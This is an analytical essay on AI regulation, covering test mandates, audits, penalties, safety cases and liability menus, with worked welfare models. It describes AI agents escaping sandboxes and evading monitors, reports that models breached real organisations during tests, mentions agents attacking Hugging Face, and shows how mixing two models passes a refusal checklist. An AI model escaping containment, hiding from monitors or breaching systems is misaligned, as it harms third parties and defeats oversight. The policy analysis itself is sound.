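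The model a developer releases may differ from the one it tested, because developers often continue training a model or change its safeguards after testing. Both state laws require a new report for a substantially modified model, but the developer's own framework sets out how it decides whether a change is large enough. If a third of dangerous models became dangerous only after testing, a test that caught 80% of the rest would catch 53% of all dangerous models. European carmakers exploited a similar gap between how cars performed in laboratory tests and on the road.

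An auditor with full access can obtain some of this missing information. Complete records would show which tests the developer ran and what it found, and a digital fingerprint of the model's files would show whether they changed before release. The testers' effort is much harder to check, because no record shows what a more determined team would have found.

### Why checklists can fail

Some regulators may have to judge a model only by its outputs. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a rule based on such *black-box* tests can keep out all providers that break the requirements but none that meet them.

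In the model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that sets how much it can earn given its test results. The regulator must design the licences so that non-compliant providers expect to earn no more than the fee, while each compliant provider can find a licence that earns it more.

This can work even if the test is unreliable. In one of their experiments, the fee is 15 and a provider can earn at most 250. If the test is pass/fail, non-compliant providers stay out when their chance of passing is 6% or less, because 6% of 250 is 15. Compliant providers join if their chance is higher than 6%. The fee therefore makes providers use what they know about their own models.

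Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist if and only if the set of non-compliant behaviours is *closed* and *convex*. The set is closed if behaviour exactly on its boundary counts as non-compliant, and convex if any random mixture of non-compliant behaviours is also non-compliant.

Convexity matters because a mixture's expected earnings under a licence are the average of what its parts would earn. If neither of two models can recover the fee, no mixture of them can either. So when the requirement classes a mixture of two non-compliant models as compliant, the regulator cannot let the mixture in without making entry profitable for at least one of the two. But when the set of non-compliant models is closed and convex, a straight boundary separates it from any given compliant provider, and the regulator can write a licence that rewards results on the provider's side.

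Checklists usually fail this condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 80% of requests for help with chemical weapons and more than 80% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Model A refuses 100% of the chemical requests but only 70% of the cyber ones, and Model B does the reverse, so both fail. A service that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 85% of each kind and passes, although neither model has improved and someone who keeps asking will soon reach the model that is weaker on that kind of request.

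Most lists of requirements have the same problem, because a provider that fails any item is non-compliant. Even if the set of failures for each item is convex, the union of these sets usually is not.

The regulator can respond by also prohibiting every mixture of failing behaviours, which keeps out all non-compliant providers but also some compliant ones. In the example, a model would have to refuse more than 90% of requests on average across the two categories. An honest developer whose single model refuses 88% of requests in each category would meet both original requirements but still have to stay out.

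The regulator could instead replace the checklist with a weighted average, which does satisfy the condition. But if it required an average above 80%, Models A and B would each pass with 85%, despite their weaknesses. The regulator therefore has to accept some loopholes, turn away some good providers or change what it requires.

Singh and colleagues demonstrate the loophole in a simulation with three prohibited patterns of results. A provider that chooses among the three at random gets a licence from a regulator that tests for each pattern separately, but not from one that tests for every mixture of the three.

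In another experiment, they show that a well-designed rule can work. They train two image classifiers to tell land birds from waterbirds, using pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds appear against water. One classifier often relies on the background instead of the bird and never earns back its fee. The other relies on the background less, and its licence reaches the maximum value.

The theorem's condition is for a perfect outcome, so a rule that fails it may still be much better than no rule. In the precaution example, a test that catches 80% of dangerous models raises welfare whether or not users relax their precautions. A checklist is worse than nothing only if the harm from its loopholes, wrongful exclusions and false assurance exceeds the harm it prevents.

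The theorem also assumes that providers know whether they comply and that the test results come from the service the public uses. A developer that submits a specially prepared version for testing can evade even a rule that meets the condition. An inspector with access to the system could detect this, and could also detect a service that mixes two failing models.

### How well people measure and use AI quality

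Recent attempts to measure AI capabilities have had serious flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. The Decoder's report on the audit, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, describes two flaws. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can inflate their scores. Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. In a safety test, the second flaw is more dangerous because it can make a capable model look harmless.

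METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates their *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that its figures were not robust. If a law set a limit on a measure like this, the same model could pass or fail depending on which estimate regulators used.

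Tests can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The incidents went back to April, and a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. If a mandate leads to more tests of dangerous capabilities, regulators should weigh such accidents against its benefits, along with the staff and computing time it requires.

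Even accurate results help only if people use them well. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) created an artificial market for AI systems with 330 participants. Each participant made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each decision, they could rely on their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

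Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw each system's accuracy score. The scores were truthful but incomplete, because a third of the bad systems scored well in tests despite poor training data. The table shows how the scores changed the number of correct answers, which was calculated from participants' earnings.

| Bad systems in the market | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
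|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.3, not statistically significant |

The benefit shrank as bad systems became more common because a high score was then weaker evidence that a system was good. When nine in ten systems were bad, only one in four high-scoring systems was good. A participant who delegated to a high-scoring system chosen at random would have been right about 34% of the time, while the experiment's designers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Participants would have done better to ignore the systems, but across the groups with and without scores, they still delegated about a third of their decisions.

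These results are some evidence against false assurance. The scores helped participants choose better systems but did not significantly change how often they delegated. However, none of the scores were misleading, participants learned after every decision whether it was right, and they bore the consequences of their own mistakes. When dangerous behaviour is rare, users get little feedback of this kind, and their mistakes may harm other people.

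The experiment also shows that people can be too cautious. Another group could identify the good system with certainty but still delegated only 58% of their decisions. In the precaution example, a fully reliable test is worth 8.5 if users relax but only 7.6 if they do not. A mandate can therefore bring less benefit than it should because people trust a good test too little.

Erlei and colleagues kept prices fixed and simulated the sellers, so their experiment cannot show whether a labelling requirement would make developers test less, improve their systems or leave the market.

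### What access, auditors and penalties can add

The strongest argument for a mandate is that it can make developers' private information easier to verify. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. The auditor has a right to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, whereas a voluntary evaluator sees what the developer chooses to show. The developer can still require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

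An audit that only checks records can turn a harmful mandate into a useful one. Suppose a developer runs the 80% test three times and reports the best result, so the test catches only 51% of dangerous models. If users trust the result, welfare is about 6.5, lower than with no mandate. If an audit forced the developer to report every run, and a single failure stopped the release, the catch rate would rise above 80%, provided the test still never fails a safe model. Even at 80%, welfare would be 7.7 before the cost of the audit, higher than with no mandate.

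The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the result depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bans payments that depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the following year, as under Gujarat's old system.

The state also sees less than the auditor. The developer must publish the audit report and send it to the authorities, but can first remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published. It must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version. Audits are yearly and need not happen before a release, so people may rely on a developer's claims for months before anyone checks them.

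Employees can provide some of the information that is still missing, since they may know that a team barely looked for a dangerous capability. Illinois protects staff responsible for addressing the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the act. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The ban gives developers a reason not to invent results. It does less to discourage weak effort, since a developer could truthfully report that it made ten attempts and found nothing.

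The penalties are small for companies of this size. In both states the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the lowest that the main duties cover, these fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. If hiding a bad result would earn a developer $10 million, neither fine would deter it, even if the state were certain to find out. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

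Fines are not the only deterrent, because a developer could lose customers if an audit exposes a false claim. The Illinois act also leaves other legal duties and remedies in force, so a developer that complies with it can still be liable under other laws.

The revenue threshold makes it less likely that compliance costs will drive firms out of the market, which is another danger of mandates. The cost of an audit is unlikely to force a company with revenue above $500 million to close. But a smaller company can release an equally dangerous model without being audited or publishing the results of its risk assessments.

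## Mandatory safety cases

An evaluation law can require a developer to test a model and publish the results, but readers still have to work out whether the results mean the model is safe. A *safety case* has to explain whether the evidence shows that the model is safe. A government could require one before a developer trains or releases an advanced model, and OpenAI has begun to write them voluntarily. The requirement can reveal which models are dangerous only if a convincing case is harder to make for a dangerous model than for a safe one.

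### The parts of a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new AI agent to write software. A very short case might look like this:

- **Claim:** The agent will not damage computers outside the company.
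- **Argument:** To do so, it would have to break out of its *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment, and a monitoring system would have to miss the attempt.
- **Evidence:** When testers told the agent to break out, it succeeded in 1 of 100 attempts. The monitor missed 3 of the 100.
- **Limits:** The case covers this version of the agent, in this sandbox, with the monitor running.

If the two safeguards fail independently, an escape attempt gets past both about 3 times in 10,000. But an agent clever enough to escape may also know how to hide from the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the successful escapes, the figure is 50 in 10,000. The test results are consistent with both figures, so the developer has to give a reason for preferring the lower one, and a reviewer can challenge that reason.

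*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that traditional safety standards list the evidence a manufacturer must produce but usually leave the argument connecting that evidence to safety implicit. The people who wrote the standards presumably debated the argument, but they generally did not record it. According to Kelly's *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011), serious accidents such as the Windscale nuclear fire and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster made industries reconsider this approach. Their existing standards were often prescriptive codes.

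*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence that AI developers can use: tests of behaviour, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement and studies of how a model works internally. The easiest argument has been that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says this argument will probably stop working for the most capable systems, and cites the stealth of the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards would contain a capable model, or that the model would not try to do harm.

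Safety arguments that rely on safeguards are hard to pass on to customers. A company that buys the agent in the example gets the model but not the developer's sandbox or monitor, so the safety case no longer applies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends that developers supply a safety justification and a reliability analysis with each model, as makers of safety-critical components for cars and railways do. An argument that the model is safe in any setting because it would not try to do harm would meet the same need, but the paper identifies no such case.

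### Who has to prove what

An authority that wants to stop the sale of a product usually has to show that it is dangerous. A mandatory safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the model is safe enough. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays off the market.

Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a leaked draft of a federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would put the burden of proof on the government, which could halt the training of a model only by convincing a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. A court order would expire after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its case again.

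Who bears the burden of proof matters most when no one can prove whether a model is safe. In that case, the draft bill would let a dangerous model stay in training, while a mandatory safety case would keep a safe model off the market.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes use of its private information, which lets it produce evidence more cheaply than the government could. But the developer has a reason to leave out whatever weakens its case.

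### What institutes and developers propose

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that safety cases could be useful in both companies' own decisions and government regulation, but that much still has to happen before they can substantially inform decisions. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue similarly. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues suggest that developers use safety cases to check whether a system meets the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, adds that the method still has open research questions.

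OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to models still in training. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

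OpenAI's guidelines cover three technical safeguards: training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, training has to pause automatically if staff do not respond to a priority alert in time. A colleague of those who wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the case is valid.

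In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi thinks full implementation would be a large improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also treat any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it.

OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slow down releases. It has also let in outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

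Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind the conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI made these arrangements itself, but it also wants binding rules. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) announced that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would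 focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI calculated its published figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

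### When a filing is informative

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an action that takes effort or money can reveal private information. Employers cannot see how able a job applicant is, but if studying is easier for able people, a degree can identify them even if it teaches them nothing useful. This works because less able people find the degree too hard to be worth getting.

A safety case can work in the same way. Let V be the value of approval to a developer, and let the cost of a convincing case be c_S for a safe developer and c_D for a dangerous one. Only safe developers file if

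c_S < V < c_D

A safety case may cost a dangerous developer more than a safe one, because the dangerous developer has to fix the model, hide bad results or invent good ones. How much more depends on how thoroughly outside reviewers check the evidence. If they accept any well-written document, a dangerous developer can hire the same consultants as a safe one and pay about the same.

A filing is what economists call *cheap talk* if it costs almost nothing to write and nobody can check anything in it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey some information when the speaker and listener want similar things, but none when their interests are far enough apart. Safe and dangerous developers both want approval, so both will claim to be safe. The exception is a developer that expects to lose more from releasing a dangerous model than it would earn. That developer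 would rather not release the model, so the regulator can believe it if it reports a danger.

### What the mandate costs and gains

Suppose one developer in ten has a dangerous model, and only the developer knows whether its model is dangerous. As in the testing example, a safe model adds 10 to welfare. A dangerous one subtracts 40, or 10 if users take precautions. Precautions themselves subtract 1 per model, and users take them unless they know a model is safe. Welfare without a mandate is again 7.0.

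Now suppose a law allows only models with a convincing safety case onto the market. Approval is worth 10 to either type of developer, and a safe developer's case costs 3. The welfare weight on profit is 1, so each unit a developer spends on its case lowers welfare by one.

If a dangerous developer's case would cost 12, only safe developers file. Users know that every approved model is safe, so they stop taking precautions. Welfare is 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 6.3.

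If a dangerous developer's case costs only 4, all developers file, and nobody learns from the filings which ones are dangerous. Users have to keep taking precautions, and developers spend an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1 on their cases. Welfare falls from 7.0 to 3.9. It would fall to 1.9 if users mistook approval for proof of safety and stopped taking precautions.

Even the informative mandate therefore lowers welfare, from 7.0 to 6.3. It adds 1 to welfare by keeping dangerous models off the market and another 1 by making precautions unnecessary, but the safety cases cost 2.7. The mandate would raise welfare only if a safe developer's case cost less than about 2.2.

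The result is very different if a dangerous model costs society 100 even when users take precautions. Welfare without a mandate is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 − 1 = −2.0. The table also shows what happens if a convincing safety case would cost every developer more than 10, so nobody files one.

| Welfare per model | No mandate | Only safe developers file | All file | Nobody files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
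| Dangerous model costs 10 despite precautions | 7.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Dangerous model costs 100 despite precautions | −2.0 | 6.3 | −5.1 | 0 |

The informative mandate now raises welfare by 8.3, and it is better than no mandate whenever a dangerous model does more than 17 in harm despite precautions. The uninformative mandate still lowers welfare, because it keeps no dangerous model off the market, however harmful.

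If nobody can write a convincing case, the mandate amounts to a ban, which is better than no rule only when the harm is large. This could happen with advanced AI if arguments from inability stop working before developers find good replacements.

A regulator could try to make an uninformative mandate informative by demanding more paperwork. If this added just over 6 to every developer's costs, filing a safety case would cost dangerous developers slightly more than 10 and safe developers slightly more than 9. Only safe developers would then file, but welfare would be about 0.9, which is better than −2.0 but much worse than 7.0.

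Competent reviewers are a less wasteful way to keep dangerous developers out. If a misleading case costs 4 to write and approval is worth 10, a dangerous developer files only if its chance of approval is above 40%. Reviewers who would reject more than 60% of misleading cases therefore deter it from filing. As long as they accept good cases, welfare rises to 6.3 minus the cost of the reviews.

Reviewers have to reject a larger share of misleading cases when approval is worth more. If approval were worth 100 and writing a misleading case still cost 4, they would have to reject more than 96% of such cases to make writing one unprofitable.

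### How a mandate can spoil a voluntary signal

Some safe developers might write safety cases without a mandate because customers pay more for models that have them. Suppose a model earns its developer 10 with a convincing case and 6.5 without one. The case is worth 3.5, so a safe developer that can write one for 3 does so. A dangerous developer whose case would cost 4 doesn't write one, so customers can tell the two developers apart.

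A mandate destroys this signal. A developer can no longer sell its model without a safety case, so a case is worth up to 10 to it instead of 3.5. The dangerous developer now pays the 4 and files one. Customers realise that the cases are now uninformative and may pay somewhat less for a model, but staying in the market is still worth far more than 4.

When filing is voluntary, users take precautions only with the dangerous models, so welfare is 0.9 × (10 − 3) − 0.1 × (10 + 1) = 5.2. Under the mandate it falls to 3.9. Of the 1.3 loss, 0.4 comes from the safety cases that developers of dangerous models file and 0.9 from the precautions that users now have to take with safe models. The loss is also 1.3 when a dangerous model does 100 in harm despite precautions, because the same models are on the market with or without the mandate.

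If misleading safety cases cost 12, however, a mandate raises welfare to 6.3, from 5.2 in a market where safe developers already file voluntarily. Safety cases still distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, and the dangerous models leave the market. But welfare is lower than in a market where nobody files, which reaches 7.0.

The same market could settle on either outcome. If nobody files, customers pay 9.65 for an average model. Filing would then raise a safe developer's earnings by only 0.35, less than the cost of 3. A regulator therefore can't tell whether a mandate would help without knowing whether developers already file.

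A mandate can also replace a signal that benefits customers. In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006), a firm can pay to prove that its product is safe or let buyers infer its safety from the price. If the firm pays for much of the harm its product does, a safe product costs it less overall because it leads to fewer claims. A safe firm can then signal that its product is safe by charging a low price that a dangerous firm would not want to match.

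For example, suppose buyers take 10 − p units of a safe product at price p, and 8 − p units of a dangerous one. Each unit costs a safe firm 4 and a dangerous firm 5, including expected liability. By Daughety and Reinganum's formula, the safe firm signals its safety by charging 5.5. A dangerous firm has nothing to gain by imitating it, since it can earn 2.25 either way.

If the law makes firms prove their products' safety, the safe firm no longer needs a low price to convince buyers. It charges the monopoly price of 7 and sells 3 units instead of 4.5. The sum of profit and consumer surplus falls from about 16.9 to 13.5, even if the proof is free.

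When the firm pays for little of the harm, a safe product usually costs more to make than a dangerous one. The safe firm then signals its safety with a high price, which reduces sales. Daughety and Reinganum find that mandatory disclosure can raise welfare in this case if safe products are common enough and disclosure is neither too expensive nor so cheap that the safe firm would disclose voluntarily.

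Mandatory disclosure can also encourage firms to make safer products. Without it, a safe firm with higher costs may earn less than a dangerous one, so firms have little reason to invest in safety. The model includes harm to buyers but not to outsiders. Prices are unlikely to reveal the risks to outsiders, because outsiders don't pay more for a safer AI model.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft had an approved safety case, but it had missed the fire hazards that led to the loss. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009.

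The Nimrod safety case took almost four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The Nimrod Review found that those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The Ministry of Defence contracted the work out to BAE Systems and accepted the result with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

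The Nimrod case resembles the example in which everyone files. An aircraft with a serious fire hazard got through the process, probably about as easily as a safe one would have, because nobody looked hard enough to tell the difference. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He criticised long and obscure documents, routine outsourcing, a lack of input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process.

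In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the Haddon-Cave Review concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. This conclusion criticises how people carried out the safety case requirement and supports carrying it out properly. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* instead summarises the Review as citing the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident.

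The Review is therefore good evidence that a safety case can be expensive and uninformative, but weaker evidence that the Nimrod would have been safer without one. The design flaws had gone unnoticed for decades, so the aircraft might well have flown with them anyway. The safety case did harm beyond its cost only if it stopped someone from looking for the flaws.

The Review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to UK MAA (2014), a presentation by the UK's military aviation regulator.

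People in AI companies also worry about paper safety. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026. In an essay that Zvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argues that the debate has to look beyond specific rules and new laws to the companies' culture. Zvi agrees that culture matters, and adds that rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture because people determined to game them can always do so. Regulators who require safety cases have no direct way to require such a culture.

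### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies partly in the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. On this view, even honest engineers may write a misleading case.

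OpenAI's requirement for a written dissent is one response to this problem because it gives someone the job of finding evidence against the case. Its value depends on whether the dissenter has enough time and access, and can criticise colleagues without damaging their own career.

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson also complains that safety work often starts too late, focuses on compliance instead of building in safety, and assumes that a system will not change. The last complaint seems especially relevant to AI models because developers often update them, and a safety case for one version may provide little evidence about the safety of the next.

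Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, reports that operators of offshore oil installations avoid the first problem by writing their safety cases at the design stage and using the hazard analysis to change the design. He also gives an example of a regulation that seemed sensible but did more harm than good, because concentrating the available water where it mattered would have worked much better. An operator that writes its own safety case can adapt its precautions to its circumstances, which a uniform rule does not allow.

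The two sides also disagree about the results in offshore oil. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil exploration and production, had experienced much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement that had attracted particular attention in the debate after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Zotov claims that the recurring major accidents in the North Sea have stopped since operators there were required to write safety cases.

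Comparing accident rates between industries, or before and after a mandate, cannot establish whether mandatory safety cases reduce accidents. Governments are more likely to require safety cases in the most dangerous industries, so offshore drilling may have more accidents than other industries because it is more dangerous. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of better equipment or lessons from earlier disasters. Major accidents are also rare, so a long period without one may be due to chance. If they occurred at random once every ten years on average, there would be a 14% chance of going 20 years without one.

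Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases deliver benefits. They consider some criticisms of safety cases easy to reject but others plausible, including the complaint that safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost.

Better accident data from these industries might still not show whether a mandatory safety case is worse than no rule. According to Kelly's history, safety cases often replaced or supplemented prescriptive codes, so a before-and-after study would mostly compare one kind of mandate with another.

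## Rules designed for a poorly informed regulator

Some rules require a regulator to know less than it would need to review safety cases. It can let firms choose between two sets of obligations, make them pay for harm, have products released in stages, limit its own worst mistake or audit at random. But each of these rules depends on the regulator or a court knowing something, and some can leave welfare lower than no rule if the regulator or court is wrong about it.

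### A choice of two tracks

In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (Wall Street Journal, March 2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argues that regulators often can't observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that developers take advantage of this. He says some companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose people more on merit than human judgement alone did, because they feared the legal exposure.

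According to *WSJ Opinion*, a summary of the article, Fryer proposes letting companies choose between two tracks. A company can accept lighter compliance duties if it is fully transparent to a certified auditor, or it can keep its secrets and be strictly liable, with penalties equal to the actual cost to society. A safe company loses little by letting the auditor in, while one that is hiding a danger expects the audit to ruin it and so chooses liability. Baron and Myerson's schedule similarly sorts firms by cost, and Singh and colleagues' licences sort AI providers by their expected test results.

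For example, suppose a model earns its developer 10, and an accident would cause 100 in harm to outsiders. The chance of an accident is 1% for a safe model and 20% for a dangerous one. The developer of a dangerous model can reduce that chance to 2% by spending 5 on precautions.

On the transparency track, the developer pays 0.5 for an audit and does not pay for accidents. The auditor recognises a dangerous model half the time, and when it does, fines and lost sales cost the developer 20. On the liability track, the developer pays for all the harm its model does.

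| Expected cost to the developer | Transparency track | Liability track |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dangerous model | 10.5 | 7 |

The developer of a safe model chooses transparency. The developer of a dangerous model chooses liability and takes precautions, because spending 5 on precautions reduces its expected payments from 20 to 2. The regulator does not have to find out which model is dangerous.

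The regulator must still know how good the auditors are. If they recognise only one dangerous model in five, transparency costs the developer of a dangerous model just 4.5. The developer then chooses the transparency track and stops taking precautions, since it no longer pays for accidents. If ordinary liability would have kept it careful, the menu is worse than no rule for this type. Similarly, Rogers found that medical devices became safer after their makers lost a defence against lawsuits.

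The penalties on Fryer's liability track also have to be about right. If they were three times the actual harm, liability would cost the developer of a dangerous model 11, so the developer would withdraw a product that adds 3 to welfare with precautions. His story about hiring algorithms also illustrates this risk, because discrimination is hard to measure and a company that cannot predict its penalties may give up a useful product.

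### Developers who do not know their own type

*WSJ Opinion* points out that some companies, such as start-ups still learning about their systems, do not know how risky those systems are. Suppose a developer knows only that one model in ten is dangerous. It expects to pay 1.5 on the transparency track and 2.9 on the liability track, so it chooses transparency. Its choice shows only that it thinks its model is probably safe. If the model is dangerous, the auditor misses this half the time, and then nobody takes precautions.

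The developer could test the model before choosing. It would choose transparency and earn 9.5 if the model is safe, or choose liability and earn 3 if it is dangerous, for an average of 8.85. Without a test it earns 8.5 on average, so the menu makes a test worth 0.35 to the developer.

However, a regulator might think it unfair to fine a developer for a danger it did not know about. Suppose the auditor instead moves such a developer to the liability track without a fine. A developer then earns 9.15 on average if it doesn't test and 8.85 if it does, even when the test is free. The menu therefore discourages testing, as a disclosure duty does, although testing would raise welfare by 0.7.

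Leniency also attracts developers who know their models are dangerous. Such a developer reduces its expected cost from 7 to 4 by claiming ignorance and choosing transparency. The regulator can prevent this only by proving what the developer knew or by fining honest developers as well.

### Liability and the limit of a firm's assets

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls people and firms "judgment proof" if they cannot pay fully for the harm they cause. Strict liability gives them too little reason to be careful.

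In the two-track example, the menu sorts developers as intended only if they have assets of more than 50. With less, a safe developer expects to pay under 0.5 on the liability track, so it has no reason to let an auditor in. Both types then choose liability, and neither is audited. If their assets are below about 28, the developer of a dangerous model also stops taking precautions.

Shavell contrasts liability with a charge on pollution, which the regulator has to set before it knows how much damage the pollution will do. A court sets damages after the harm has happened, when it is easier to measure.

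*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984), the published version of his model, concludes that society generally gains from using both liability and regulation. The best standard to combine with liability is never stricter than the best standard without liability, because liability already makes some firms do more. In the example that produced the $86.12 standard, the best standard is $70 when liability is strong and $76 when each party has assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of being sued. The $76 standard affects only parties that could do less than about $31,000 of harm. When liability is weak, the best standard is the full $86.12, which binds every party, so liability adds nothing.

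The largest accident in Shavell's example costs $100,000. If an accident would instead cost $10 million, his formulas imply that a party with $80,000 in assets spends about $89 on care under strong liability, exactly as if the accident would cost $80,000, while the ideal amount is $138. The table compares spending under liability with standards set by regulators who misjudge the harm by a factor of ten.

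| Rule for a $10 million accident | Spending on care | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strong liability alone | $89 | $1,478 |
| Standard based on harm of $1 million | $115 | $215 |
| Standard based on harm of $10 million | $138 | $148 |
| Standard based on harm of $100 million | $161 | $162 |

A standard set by a regulator who badly misjudges the harm still does much better than liability alone. It would do worse only if the regulator underestimated the harm by a factor of more than about 139, or overestimated it by an absurd amount. This result depends on precautions being cheap compared with the harm, and on no firm leaving the market because of the standard.

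Shavell also considers firms that misjudge their own risk. In this case, part of the harm is common to all parties, and only the regulator knows its size. It may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and the parties assume the average of $10,000. With strong liability, the best standard to add is $81 if the common harm is $20,000 and $70 if it is $10,000. If the common harm is zero, the regulator should set no standard, because the parties already take more than enough care. Shavell notes that the regulator may not be able to share what it knows easily, because information about risk may be too complex or technical.

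Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, suggests that society has broadly chosen well in relying mainly on liability for typical accidents and on regulation for major hazards to health or the environment. By the same reasoning, liability suits ordinary harms from AI, such as mistakes in a customer's accounts. A standard meant to prevent catastrophes is likely to be worth having even if the regulator can set it only roughly.

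### Releasing a product in stages

If neither the developer nor the regulator knows how dangerous a product is, they can try it on a small group first. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model a developer whose AI system may harm people who don't use it. The developer is more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

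One proposed policy has two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or only a trial with a maximum number of users that it sets. After seeing the trial's results, it either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

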